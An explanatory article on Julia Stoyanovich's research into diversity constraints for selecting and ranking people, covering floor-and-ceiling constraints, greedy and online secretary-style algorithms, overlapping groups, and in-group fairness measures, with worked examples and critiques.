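# Julia Stoyanovich's work on diversity constraints in set selection and ranking

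## Selecting people by score under diversity constraints

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University, where she directs the Center for Responsible AI. Much of her research concerns algorithms that rank or select people. She served on New York City's task force on automated decision systems, the first of its kind in an American city according to NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026).

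Employers and universities usually score applicants one at a time, using grades, test results or a statistical model's prediction, and then take the highest scorers. Many also want a diverse group. *Diversity in Big Data* (2017), a review by Drosou, Jagadish and colleagues, including Stoyanovich, observes that diversity is a quality of a collection. A rule that looks at each applicant separately therefore cannot guarantee it. According to the review, diversity in hiring opens economic opportunity to people of different backgrounds and can make teams better at solving problems. A research hospital choosing patients for a study needs diversity so that its sample resembles the population.

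The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) illustrates the problem with a university admissions officer choosing four of eight applicants to interview. The officer scores each applicant by adding up their school grades, verbal SAT and mathematics SAT, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Applicant | Sex | Race | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | male | White | 14 |
| c | male | Asian | 12 |
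| d | female | White | 11 |
| e | male | White | 10 |
| f | female | Asian | 8 |
| k | female | Black | 7 |
| l | male | Black | 6 |
| o | female | White | 4 |

A candidate's *score* is a single number representing their quality or relevance. The institution selects k of n candidates, here 4 of 8. The *top-k* are the k candidates with the highest scores, and the *utility* of a selection is the sum of its candidates' scores. In this example, the top-4 are b, c, d and e, with a utility of 47. A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the institution requires representation. A *group* is all the candidates who share one value of a sensitive attribute, such as all the women.

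Half of the applicants are women, but only one of the top four is. Replacing e with f adds a second woman and lowers the utility to 45. These results depend on the score, which the method takes as given. The survey also gives the same eight people a score predicted from the past performance of humanities students, which ranks three women, k, f and o, first.

Stoyanovich came to the problem by measuring fairness in rankings. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich 2016, published 2017) compares a protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole pool. It divides each gap by the logarithm of the cut-off, so that the top of the list counts most, and scales the total to run from 0 (best) to 1. A second version replaces the simple difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are,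 which can handle more than two groups. The two versions can give quite different results. For close to 7,000 criminal defendants ranked by number of prior arrests, with race as the attribute, the first gave 0.23 and the second 0.04.

A measure of this sort shows how far a ranking departs from parity, but not which ranking to use instead. The 2017 review lists the main ways of choosing one. An institution can maximise a weighted sum of utility and diversity, or it can set a threshold for diversity and maximise utility among the selections that reach it. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) point out in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* that if one group scores much higher than the rest, the score gap can outweigh the diversity term in a weighted sum, and the group still dominates. Stoyanovich and her co-authors chose a threshold, which holds however large the gap is.

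### Floors and ceilings

The formal problem comes from Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish (2018), in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints*. One sensitive attribute divides the n candidates into d groups, and each candidate belongs to exactly one of them. Group i has nᵢ members, of whom the institution selects kᵢ. The task is to

> maximise the sum of the scores of the selected candidates,
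> subject to floorᵢ ≤ kᵢ ≤ ceilᵢ for every group i, and Σᵢ kᵢ = k.

Each floor or ceiling is a *diversity constraint*. The *constrained optimum* is the highest utility of any selection that meets all the constraints, and the *cost of diversity* is the difference between the utility of the unconstrained top-k and the constrained optimum. For the admissions officer who wants two women and two men, the constrained optimum is 45 and the cost of diversity is 2.

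Different floors and ceilings express different ideas of diversity. Under proportional representation, group i should fill k·nᵢ/n of the places. This is seldom a whole number, and rounding to the nearest one can leave places unfilled. For example, if three groups of equal size compete for ten places, each is due 3.33, which rounds to three, so only nine places are filled. Stoyanovich and colleagues therefore round k·nᵢ/n down for the floor and up for the ceiling, so that each of the three groups receives three or four places. They add that looser bounds are often acceptable. In a class of 821, an exact split by gender would be 410 and 411, but they doubt anyone would accuse a university of discrimination for admitting 407 women and 414 men.

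Coverage requires only a floor of one, meaning at least one person from every group. This is impossible if there are more groups than places, but a ceiling of one then spreads the places over as many groups as possible. A floor of one can lead to tokenism, the selection of a single representative for show. An institution can guard against this by raising the floor, for example to five per group, provided that 5d ≤ k.

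A set of such constraints can be met if and only if no floor exceeds the size of its group, the floors add up to at most k, and the ceilings, each capped at the size of its group, add up to at least k.

Some institutions need a ranking as well as a set. The admissions officer interviews people in ranked order, so it matters who is near the top. Celis and colleagues therefore set bounds on every prefix of the ranking, meaning the first place, the first two places, and so on. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) adopts the floors from this scheme. For each group and each p up to k, at least a stated number of the group's members must be among the first p. Among the eight applicants, the order b, c, d, f has the right proportions over four places but puts two men first. Swapping c and d gives man, woman, man, woman, which is proportional at every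 prefix. The utility stays at 45 because a plain sum ignores order. The 2022 survey also describes a discounted sum, in which lower places count for less. Under that measure, the swap lowers the utility slightly, from about 30.5 to 30.4.

### Choosing from a known pool

If the institution has every application in hand, a short procedure finds the constrained optimum. (Candidates who arrive in sequence, each needing an answer on the spot, call for a different one.) It begins by subtracting the sum of the floors from k. The difference is the *slack*, the number of places that no group has reserved. The procedure then goes down the list of candidates from the highest score:

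1. If the candidate's group is still below its floor, accept the candidate.
2. If the group has reached its floor but not its ceiling, and some slack remains, accept the candidate and reduce the slack by one.
3. Otherwise, skip the candidate.

It stops after k acceptances. Acceptances beyond the floors can never outnumber the slack, so the places that other groups still need remain free.

Stoyanovich and colleagues give an example with twelve items, six blue and six red, from which three are selected (k = 3), with either one or two of each colour. The floors take up two places, which leaves a slack of one. The four best items score 9, 8, 7 and 6; the first three are blue and the fourth is red. The procedure accepts the 9 to fill the blue floor and uses the slack for the 8. It skips the 7, because blue has reached its ceiling and the last place must go to a red item, and accepts the 6. The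 utility is 23, compared with 24 for the unconstrained top 3. The procedure examines only four of the twelve items here. In general it never examines an item that scores below the lowest-scoring one selected, although it may have to read the whole list if the best member of some group comes last.

A greedy rule, which always takes the best available candidate, works here, although such rules often fail on other problems because an attractive early choice can force a bad one later. If a selection includes one member of a group and leaves out a higher-scoring member of the same group, swapping the two raises the utility and changes no group's count, because each person counts towards only one group. The best selection therefore takes the top scorers from each group, including at least enough to meet that group's floor. Each remaining place can go to the highest scorer left whose group is below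 its ceiling. This uses one place overall and one under that group's ceiling but doesn't restrict any other group, so choosing a lower scorer instead gains nothing.

Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, reach the same conclusion by a more general route. They consider all the partial selections that can still be completed into a valid one. When groups don't overlap, these form a matroid, a family of sets in which, given any two sets of different sizes, some member of the larger can be added to the smaller to give another set in the family. Greedy choice maximises a sum of scores on any matroid. The argument also covers groups nested inside one another, such as countries within continents.

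### When groups overlap

Race and gender are not nested, and an institution may set constraints on each separately. Stoyanovich and colleagues remark that their statements carry over, with minor modifications, to several attributes treated independently. The constraints do carry over, but the greedy procedure is no longer guaranteed to find the set with the highest total score. In the admissions table, suppose there are only two places, for one man and one woman, of whom one must be White and the other Asian. A greedy rule takes b, the White man with 14, and must then take f, the only Asian woman, with 8, for a total of 22. The Asian man c and the White woman d together have 23. The swap that justified the greedy rule before no longer always works, because exchanging one man for another can violate the constraints on race.

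The added difficulty depends on the number of attributes. Bredereck and colleagues show that with two attributes, a more elaborate method still finds the constrained optimum in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The method looks for the best selection that lies in two matroids at once. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, obtain a similar result when each candidate belongs to at most two groups and the committee's value is the sum of individual scores.

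With three attributes, deciding whether any selection meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it for every input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Bredereck and colleagues prove this by turning an older NP-hard problem into a selection problem. The older problem starts with a collection of triples, each with one element from each of three lists, and the task is to find a set of triples that uses every element exactly once. In the selection problem, each triple becomes a candidate, each list becomes a sensitive attribute with the list's elements as its values, and every value has a floor and a ceiling of one. A valid selection is then a solution to the older problem, so a fast test for whether a valid selection exists would also show whether the older problem has a solution. Three attributes can plausibly arise in practice. Celis, Huang and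 Vishnoi mention the New Zealand parliament, which has requirements on political parties, special interest groups and Māori representation.

For rankings with bounds on every prefix, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi proved the same hardness when a candidate can belong to three or more groups, and left open the case in which a candidate can belong to two. Yang and colleagues cite this theorem as their reason for using integer programming, a general technique that can take exponential time but is often quick in practice. The theorem supports their choice when the number of attributes is unrestricted, but it does not show that the problem is intractable with only race and gender. With only those two attributes, choosing an unordered set is tractable.

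The hardness proofs also rely on there being many groups. In the puzzle above, each attribute has as many values as there are places to fill. With three races and two genders there are only six combinations, and ten places can be divided among them in 3,003 ways. A computer can try every division, fill each combination's places with its top scorers, and keep the highest-scoring selection that meets the constraints. With five races, two genders and six age bands, there are 60 combinations and about 340 billion divisions, which makes trying them all impractical.

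The 2018 paper proposes merging the attributes to avoid this difficulty. Race with three values and gender with two become one attribute with six values, such as "Black woman", so everyone again belongs to exactly one group. People of mixed race get a separate value for the same reason. The greedy procedure is then optimal again. Merging also lets the institution set the number of women from a racial minority higher or lower than the separate shares of women and of that minority would imply.

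But merging changes the problem. A requirement of one man and one woman, one White and one Asian, allows either a White man and an Asian woman or an Asian man and a White woman. No single set of floors and ceilings on the merged groups allows exactly those two pairs, so someone has to choose between them beforehand, without knowing which has the higher utility. Rounding can also loosen a proportional constraint. A pool of 100 might have 57 women, 19 from each of three races, and 43 men, divided 14, 14 and 15. For k = 10, each of the six merged groups has a proportional share between one and two places, so each gets a floor of one and a ceiling of two. A selection of six men and four women passes, even though a proportional constraint on gender alone would have required at least five women.

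## Deciding on candidates one at a time

The procedure for a known pool requires every score before the first choice. An employer who interviews over several weeks often has to answer each applicant before meeting the next. The standard model of this situation is the *secretary problem*, in which an employer wants to hire the best of n applicants, who arrive in random order. The employer knows n, learns an applicant's quality only at the interview, and must then make a final decision to hire or reject that person.

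The best strategy is to interview the first n/e applicants, about 37 per cent, without hiring anyone (the *warm-up period*), and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of those, or the last applicant if nobody is. Here e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three applicants. Rejecting the first and hiring the next one who is better finds the best applicant in three of the six possible orders, compared with a third of the time when hiring at random.

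The figure n/e comes from a short calculation. Let n be large and let the warm-up cover a fraction x of the sequence. If the best applicant arrives at a later point t, the strategy succeeds only if the best of the earlier arrivals came during the warm-up. Otherwise the employer has already hired someone. The probability of this is x/t, and adding it up over all t from x to 1 gives

> ∫ₓ¹ (x/t) dt = −x ln x.

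This is largest at x = 1/e, where it also equals 1/e. The strategy therefore finds the best applicant about 37 per cent of the time, and no strategy can guarantee more when n is large.

In the k-choice version, the employer hires k people and wants the highest expected utility. Under a natural rule, the employer records the k highest scores from the warm-up, then hires anyone who beats the lowest score on the list and deletes that score, so the bar rises with each hire. Theorists judge such a rule by its *competitive ratio*, the best utility possible in hindsight divided by the rule's expected utility, in the worst case. Babaioff and colleagues report a proof that this rule's ratio is at most e for every k, so the employer can expect at least 37 per cent of the best possible utility.

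Robert Kleinberg proved in 2005 that a more elaborate rule does better for large k. The best achievable ratio lies between 1 + c/√k and 1 + C/√k for two constants c and C, so it approaches 1 as k grows. Stoyanovich and colleagues cite this result with the bounds 1 + c√k and 1 + C√k, which must be a misprint, because the ratio would then grow with k and eventually exceed the e that the simpler rule already achieves. *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* gives Kleinberg's guarantee as a fraction 1 − 5/√k of the optimum. That is 50 per cent for k = 100 and 90 per cent for k = 2,500, but for k up to 62 the simpler rule's factor of e is the better guarantee.

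### A bar for each group

Stoyanovich and colleagues add floors and ceilings to the k-choice version and call it the *diverse k-choice secretary problem*. They assume the institution knows n and the size of each group in advance, because applicants declare characteristics such as gender or race when they apply, whereas the institution learns their quality only at the interview.

The algorithm runs several secretary problems side by side. In each group i it observes the first nᵢ/e members, rounded down, and remembers the floorᵢ highest scores. For the slack places, which no group has reserved, it observes the first n/e candidates of any group and remembers as many scores as there are slack places. One person can count towards both warm-ups. The algorithm rejects anyone who arrives during their own group's warm-up and treats each later candidate as follows:

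1. If the group is below its floor, accept a candidate who beats the lowest score remembered for the group. Accept any candidate if the group has only just enough members left to reach its floor.
2. Otherwise, if the common warm-up is over, slack remains and the group is below its ceiling, accept a candidate who beats the lowest score on the common list.
3. Otherwise, accept any candidate whose group is below its ceiling if the number of such candidates still to come, including this one, equals the number of empty places.

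The third rule is flawed because it counts people and ignores how much room their groups have. If two places are empty and the last two eligible candidates belong to a group with room for one, the algorithm accepts the first and leaves a place empty. A safer rule would accept a candidate whenever rejecting them would make a valid selection of k people impossible.

The paper traces the algorithm on a stream of twelve items, six blue and six red, from which it must select three (k = 3), with one or two of each colour. The blue warm-up sets a bar of 6 and the red warm-up a bar of 4. The fourth item, a blue 8, fills blue's floor, and the ninth, a red 9, fills red's, leaving one slack place. The common warm-up covers the first four items, so the blue 8 also sets the common bar at 8. Only the 9 beats that, and it has already filled red's floor. The algorithm therefore rejects a 7 near the end and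 has to take the last item, a 5. The utility is 22, while the constrained optimum is 24. The three highest scores, 9, 8 and 7, include both colours, so the constraints do not lower the optimum, and the whole shortfall comes from having to decide on each item as it arrives.

The members of each group arrive in random order among themselves, so filling the places reserved by a group's floor is a k-choice problem with floorᵢ in place of k. By the k-choice theorem, the expected total score for those places is at least 1/e of the sum of the group's floorᵢ highest scores. Kleinberg found better ratios for large k, but a large k doesn't improve the ratio here when the floors are small, as they often are.

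For the slack places, Stoyanovich and colleagues assert the same factor without proving it, and a counterexample shows it can fail. In the counterexample, there are ten places and twenty groups, with a ceiling of one per group and no floors, so all ten places are slack. One group has 1,000 members who score between 10 and 11. Each of the other nineteen has 100 members, one scoring 9 and the rest 0. The constrained optimum is about 92. During the common warm-up, the large group almost certainly supplies all ten remembered scores, so the bar is above 10. One member of that group gets in, the ceiling excludes the rest, and nobody who scores 9 can pass the bar. The remaining places go to late arrivals, nearly all of whom score 0. The expected utility is about 12, an eighth of the optimum.

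A recent algorithm does achieve the factor e. *The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True* (Singla, 2026) proved that for any matroid, an online algorithm can accept each member of the best selection with probability at least 1/4. *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem* (Huang, 2026) raised this to 1/e. Bredereck and colleagues showed that when groups do not overlap, the partial selections that can still be extended to a valid one form a matroid, so these results cover floors, ceilings and slack together.

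Huang's algorithm rejects everyone in the first 1/e of the time. After that it considers only arrivals who belong to the best selection from the candidates so far, and accepts each with a calculated probability. This can leave places empty, but an institution that knows the group sizes can fill them by also accepting anyone whose rejection would make a valid selection impossible. Every valid way of filling the remaining places includes that person, so accepting them never takes a place from someone the algorithm would accept later.

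### Common and separate warm-ups

Zehlike and colleagues explain the case for separate warm-ups with six new applicants, of whom an admissions officer must choose one man and one woman. They arrive in this order:

| Applicant | a | e | b | f | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | man | woman | man | woman | man | woman |
| Score | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

With a common warm-up, the officer observes a and e and sets a bar of 7. The officer then accepts b, rejects f and cannot accept a second man. The other place goes to d, the last woman and the weakest, for a total of 11. With separate warm-ups, the officer uses a to set a bar of 7 for men and e to set a bar of 4 for women. The officer then accepts b and f, for a total of 13. The best possible pair, c and f, has a total of 14.

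This order is a best case for separate warm-ups. Under the common bar, the officer always chooses the last woman to arrive, which is the same as picking a woman at random when the order is random. Over all possible orders, the chosen woman scores 4 on average with the common bar and 4.33 with separate bars. The survey objects to the common bar because it denies the better-qualified women an opportunity. It can also set a bad precedent if the women chosen in their place do poorly.

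Stoyanovich and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, using a measure they call *accuracy*. They subtracted the lowest score in the data from every score, then divided the selected candidates' total by the total for the best set that satisfies the diversity constraints. For example, if the lowest score is 100, the selected pair has 225 and 200, and the best valid pair has 300 and 250, the accuracy is 225/350, or 64 per cent. Because the benchmark itself satisfies the constraints, accuracy doesn't measure how much they reduce utility compared with the unconstrained top-k.

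The test used 10,000 synthetic items in two equal groups. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.5 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B, and the algorithm selected between 2 and 100 items, half from each group. With a common warm-up, accuracy was lower for A than for B at every selection size. With separate warm-ups, accuracy was higher for both groups than with a common one, and similar between them.

Under these rules, no member of A can exceed a threshold set by B's scores, so A's places go to its last arrivals. These score 0.25 on average, while the best members of A score almost 0.5, which implies an accuracy of about 50 per cent. B probably loses accuracy because the common list holds k scores although B has only k/2 places, which makes the threshold too low. The experiment is an extreme case, since every member of B outscores every member of A. Groups with overlapping scores would differ less.

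### Keeping a waiting list

Universities often put applicants on a waiting list instead of rejecting them. A second algorithm by Stoyanovich and colleagues keeps a waiting list for each group, holding its best members so far, up to the group's ceiling and including those from the warm-up. The algorithm continues until enough later arrivals have scored above the bar in every group with a floor and the lists together hold at least k people. It then selects from these lists using the procedure for a known pool.

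On the twelve-item stream, this version stops at the ninth item. The blue list then holds 8 and 6 and the red list holds 9 and 4, so it selects 9, 8 and 6, for a utility of 23. It misses the 7, which arrives later. Stopping early can occasionally give it a lower utility than the version without a list.

Stoyanovich and her co-authors tested both versions on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans in 2016, which had 27 women and 373 men. Each version had to choose two women and two men (k = 4), using net worth as the score. Each experiment used 100 random orders, with the warm-up set to its full length, a quarter of it or a sixteenth. With a full warm-up, the waiting-list version often matched the constrained optimum. The version without a list was clearly less accurate, and its accuracy varied widely in runs that reached the end of the sequence. Shorter warm-ups let both versions stop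 sooner, often with similar accuracy.

Much of the gap between the two versions comes from the length of the warm-up. A full warm-up covers 9 women and 137 men. If the richest woman is among the 9, at most one later woman can pass, because the first to pass removes the lower of the two remembered scores and leaves the richest woman's, which nobody can beat. The same applies to the men. In about 58 per cent of random orders, the warm-up includes the richest woman, the richest man or both, and the version without a list must then give at least one place to a last arrival. The waiting-list version finds exactly the constrained optimum because it reads all 400 names before deciding. An employer can do this only if the best candidates are willing to wait.

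Very short warm-ups are risky for small groups. At a sixteenth of the full length, the number of women in the warm-up rounds down to zero, so the version without a list accepts the first two women who arrive, whatever their scores. Accuracy on this task is a single figure for both sexes, which can hide this result.

Another test on synthetic data, with k = 10 and proportional constraints, also suggests that small groups make the results less reliable. Without a waiting list, the variance of accuracy was 0.019 when the lower-scoring group made up half the pool and 0.080 when it made up a tenth. With a waiting list, the variance did not differ significantly.

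### Random order, known group sizes and a single attribute

All these guarantees require candidates to arrive in random order. If candidates can arrive in any order, Babaioff and colleagues note, no rule for choosing one candidate can guarantee more than about 1/n of the best score. The guarantee for the floors is somewhat more robust, because it depends only on the order within each group. It still holds if women tend to apply later than men, provided the order within each sex is random. It fails if the strongest members of a group apply first, because the algorithm rejects them during the warm-up and then holds everyone else to their standard.

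The algorithm also relies on the group sizes to decide when to start accepting people regardless of score. If an institution expects 30 women but only 27 arrive, it may reject the 27th even though it still needs one, because it expects three more. If it expects 24 and still needs one when the 24th arrives, it accepts her whatever her score, even though three more are coming.

*Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee* (Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions and lets a person belong to several groups, but it assumes known upper and lower limits on the scores. Its deterministic algorithm, which is proved to have the best competitive ratio of its kind, fills each floor with the first arrivals from the group, whatever their scores, and then applies thresholds to the remaining places. The institution can't risk rejecting a member of a group before its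 floor is filled, because it doesn't know whether another will come. The floors are met as long as enough members apply.

*Diversity-Fair Online Selection* (Hu, Li and Wu, 2025) also examines the value of knowing the group sizes. In its model, candidates have no quality scores, differ only in which of d possibly overlapping attributes they have, and arrive in the worst possible order. The aim is to maximise the expected representation of the attribute that fares worst. A simple policy draws one attribute at random and accepts the first k people who have it, which guarantees 1/d of the best achievable value. If the institution knows exactly how many candidates have each attribute, a better policy guarantees a fraction of order 1/√d. Even the smallest error in those numbers lowers the worst-case guarantee to order 1/d, though Hu, Li and Wu add that small errors need not reduce performance this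 much in practice.

Hu and colleagues' guarantee, 1/(4(2+√2)√d), exceeds 1/d only when there are at least 187 attributes, so the improvement is mostly theoretical for an employer with a few groups. Their kind of fairness is also weaker than a floor, because it applies only to averages over the policy's random choices. The simple policy can select k people who all share one attribute and still meet its guarantee.

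Overlapping groups are harder to handle online than in a known pool. Merging race and gender into one attribute keeps the 2018 algorithm applicable but makes each group smaller. If the 27 women on the *Forbes* list were divided equally among three races, the warm-up for each group of women would cover only three people. As an alternative, Singla shows that when candidates arrive in random order, an online algorithm with separate ceilings on m attributes can achieve a competitive ratio of order m³. For race and gender, this ratio is constant regardless of the pool's size, but the result does not ensure that the selection meets any floors. *Online Selection of Diverse Committees* (2021) also treats several attributes at once and studies how many people an institution must see to come close to proportional representation.

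The 2018 problem also assumes that everyone agrees on the scores. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin (2025), in *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, consider a hiring board in a mathematics department, half theoreticians and half applied mathematicians, who each prefer candidates from their own field. They want the selection to be fair to the board's members. When members give numerical scores and candidates arrive one at a time, no rule can guarantee even an approximate form of a standard proportionality requirement from voting theory.

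## Fairness among members of the same group

Diversity constraints on two attributes at once can change which members of a group an institution selects, as well as how many. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with twelve candidates for a committee of four. Each candidate's score is in brackets.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
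| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The highest possible total score is 373, from A, B, G and K. This committee includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates, but leaves out the two best women (C and D), the two best Black candidates (E and F) and the two best Asian candidates (I and J). Choosing A, C, E and K instead lowers the total by one point and includes the best man, woman, White candidate and Black candidate (E ties with F).

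*In-group fairness* requires that no rejected member of a group scores higher than an accepted member of the same group. The top-k always meets this requirement. The constrained optimum also meets it when the constraints are on a single attribute, because it takes the top scorers from each group. With two attributes, replacing someone with a higher scorer from the same group may break a constraint. Exchanging G for C would keep two women on the committee but leave it without a Black member.

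G counts towards the requirements for both women and Black candidates, and K counts towards those for both women and Asian candidates. A and B meet the remaining requirements, which are for two men and a White member. The constraints work like bonus points. Suppose the institution adds 1.5 points to every woman's score, 6.8 to every Black candidate's and 10.8 to every Asian candidate's. The four highest adjusted scores are then A's (99), G's and K's (98.3 each) and B's (98). G overtakes C, who has 97.5, because G receives two bonuses and C receives one.

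With a single attribute, everyone in a group gets the same bonus, so their order within the group can't change. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model of hiring where the employer also chooses the order in which to inspect candidates. The best policy for selecting equally from two groups raises the priority of everyone in one group by a fixed amount and lowers it for everyone in the other.

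The loss tends to fall on low-scoring groups because they are the ones that need a bonus. Members of a high-scoring group are selected on their scores alone, so they are selected in order of score.

### Two measures

Yang and colleagues measure in-group fairness on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler measure, *IGF-Ratio*, is

> lowest accepted score in the group ÷ highest rejected score in the group,

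with a maximum of 1. The two committees compare as follows.

| Group | A, B, G, K | A, C, E, K |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 91/98 = 0.929 |
| Women | 86/96 = 0.896 | 86/95 = 0.905 |
| White | 1 | 96/98 = 0.980 |
| Black | 90/91 = 0.989 | 1 |
| Asian | 86/87 = 0.989 | 86/87 = 0.989 |

The value for women, which is the lowest, rises slightly, while the values for men and White candidates fall. Including the best woman in the second committee hardly affects the ratio for women, because it depends only on the lowest accepted woman, who is K in both cases, and the best rejected one.

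The second measure, *IGF-Aggregated*, takes more people into account. For each accepted member, it adds up the scores from the group's highest scorer down to that member and calculates the fraction that belongs to accepted members. The group's value is the smallest of these fractions. With the first committee, the fractions for women are 90/281 at G and 176/456 at K, so the value is 0.32. With the second committee, they are 1 at C and 182/456 at K, so the value is 0.40.

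The two measures can rank the same selections differently. The committee A, C, G and I also totals 372. Its lowest IGF-Ratio, 87/98 = 0.888 for men, is worse than the lowest on either of the other committees. But its lowest IGF-Aggregated value is slightly better than that of A, C, E and K (0.3309 against 0.3308).

Other researchers have defined the requirement differently. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to yes-or-no decisions based on each person's predicted probability of a good outcome. In the most extreme violation it describes, every accepted member of a group has a lower probability than every rejected member. For rankings, *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) lists sensitivity to order within a group among six properties that a fairness measure should have. If a more relevant member of the protected group is ranked below a less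 relevant one, swapping them should improve the group's result. Such a swap would not change the two measures above, because they depend only on who is selected.

### Finding a balanced selection

Yang and colleagues find the best selection with an *integer linear program*, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the institution accepts candidate i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is the candidate's score. The program maximises Σ xᵢsᵢ subject to the diversity constraints and a minimum level of in-group fairness, q, for each group. Further variables record each candidate's position, so that floors can also apply to every prefix of a ranking.

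The lowest accepted score depends on who is accepted, so the program needs a way to express IGF-Ratio linearly. It gives each group two extra variables, a and b, and requires for every member i:

> a ≤ (λ − (λ − 1)xᵢ)·sᵢ
> b ≥ (1 − xᵢ)·sᵢ
> a ≥ q·b

Here λ is the highest score in the pool divided by the lowest, which must be positive. If the institution accepts i, the first line becomes a ≤ sᵢ and the second has no effect. If it rejects i, the second line becomes b ≥ sᵢ, and the first becomes a ≤ λsᵢ, which has no effect because λsᵢ is at least the highest score in the pool. Across the group, a is at most the lowest accepted score and b is at least the highest rejected score, so the third line can hold only if the group's ratio is at least q.

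IGF-Aggregated needs only one constraint for each member i of a group:

> Σ xₕsₕ ≥ q·xᵢ·Σ sₕ

Both sums run over the members h who score at least as much as i. Selection with overlapping groups is NP-hard in general, but standard software took only a few minutes to solve the program in the slowest experiment.

The diversity constraints may not allow every group to reach 1, so q still has to be chosen for each group. Yang and colleagues treat this as a fair division problem, in which the k places are the goods and a group's in-group fairness measures how well it is treated. They adopt *leximin*, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on.

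A binary search finds the solution, starting with q = 0.5 for every group. If some selection meets this, the search tries 0.75, and otherwise 0.25, halving the step each time. Ten trials narrow the highest achievable q to within a thousandth. The search then fixes the value of the group that prevents q from rising further and repeats for the others. With the twelve candidates and IGF-Ratio, it reaches 0.905, where women are the limiting group. It then raises the remaining minimum to 0.929, for men, and ends with A, C, E and K. If two selections have the same minimum but a different group has the lowest value in each, the search has to try fixing each of those groups to be sure of finding the leximin solution.

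Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. In this example it raises the value for women by 0.009 but lowers it by 0.071 for men and 0.020 for White candidates. Yang and colleagues mention maximising the Nash social welfare, the product of the groups' values, as an alternative for future work. The product is 0.88 for the original committee (A, B, G and K) and 0.81 for the balanced one (A, C, E and K), so this rule would rank the original higher.

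### Medical visits and university departments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 5,110 people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of health care use. A person's score was the number of times they had needed medical care, and everyone in the sample had a score above 5. The sensitive attributes were race, with eight groups, and age, with two. They ranked the top k people for k = 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, requiring every prefix of the ranking to represent each group in rough proportion to its share of the data. For k = 20, for example, at least 11 people had to be middle-aged and at least 8 young.

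Before balancing, some groups had values below 0.1 on both measures, while others had very high values. Since no score in the sample was below 6, an IGF-Ratio under 0.1 means that someone with more than 60 visits was passed over for a member of the same group with less than a tenth as many. American Indian and young respondents, who tended to have low scores, had the lowest values. Selecting a young American Indian counted towards two constraints while taking one place.

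Leximin balancing raised the lowest value at every k. Under IGF-Aggregated, American Indian respondents gained a lot, and Chinese and young respondents gained noticeably. White respondents became significantly worse off, especially at larger k. The groups' values, which had split into high and low clusters, moved towards the middle.

The second dataset was much smaller, covering 51 American computer science departments scored by number of publications. The attributes were size (large or small) and region (five areas), and k ranged from 8 to 16. Small departments and those in the South Center and South Atlantic areas fared worst before balancing, and the method again evened out the values. Yang and colleagues observed that, other things being equal, larger gaps between groups' average scores led to greater imbalance. Balancing also lowered utility, though usually by much less than the diversity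 constraints had.

These results support the explanation of the cause and show that the method works on real score distributions. They are weaker evidence of unfairness to people, because being left off a list of frequent patients is not like being turned down for a job. Zehlike and colleagues criticize research on fair ranking more generally for seldom explaining why a dataset suits the definition of fairness being tested.

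### Whether scores are comparable across groups

On the first committee, C loses her place to G, who scored six points lower. Whether this is unfair to C as a woman depends on what the scores mean. Zehlike and colleagues defend in-group fairness with a *luck-egalitarian* view of equal opportunity, which they trace to Ronald Dworkin and John Roemer. On this view, an institution should compare people's qualifications after adjusting for circumstances they are not responsible for.

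Suppose that scores reflect both effort, such as studying for a test, and circumstances. In 2015, the average mathematics SAT score was 534 for White test-takers and 428 for Black test-takers, a gap often attributed to inequalities early in life. A score difference between two Black candidates is then a better indication of effort than a difference between a Black and a White candidate. If effort deserves reward, the best scorers in each group have a strong claim to a place. A rule that takes White candidates in order but skips the best Black candidates rewards effort unequally. The version for candidates who arrive one at a time applies the same idea by giving each group its own warm-up period.

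The rival view is *formal* equality of opportunity, under which the most qualified candidate should win and the institution doesn't correct for how people became qualified. Scores are then comparable across all candidates, so B, with 98, can complain that the second committee leaves him out but includes C, with 96, and E, with 91. Someone who holds this view but has to meet the diversity constraints has reason to prefer the committee of A, B, G and K, which meets them with the smallest loss of total score.

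However, the luck-egalitarian argument doesn't fully support the two measures. The lowest IGF-Ratio on the balanced committee comes from comparing K, an Asian woman who scored 86, with D, a White woman who scored 95. If scores are not comparable between races, that difference is poor evidence of unfairness to women. The argument does justify comparing K with L, the other Asian woman, but the original committee was already fair in that comparison. Exchanging two people of the same race and sex never affects a diversity constraint, so the constrained optimum never picks the lower scorer over the higher one. The measures therefore detect unfairness only between people who share one attribute and differ in the other.

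This also complicates the claim by Zehlike and colleagues that the method counteracts *intersectional discrimination*, the compounded disadvantage of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, such as Black women. In the example, balancing replaces B and G with C and E, so the committee's only Black woman loses her place while a White woman and a Black man gain one. More generally, counting towards two floors helps a candidate, and balancing reduces that advantage.

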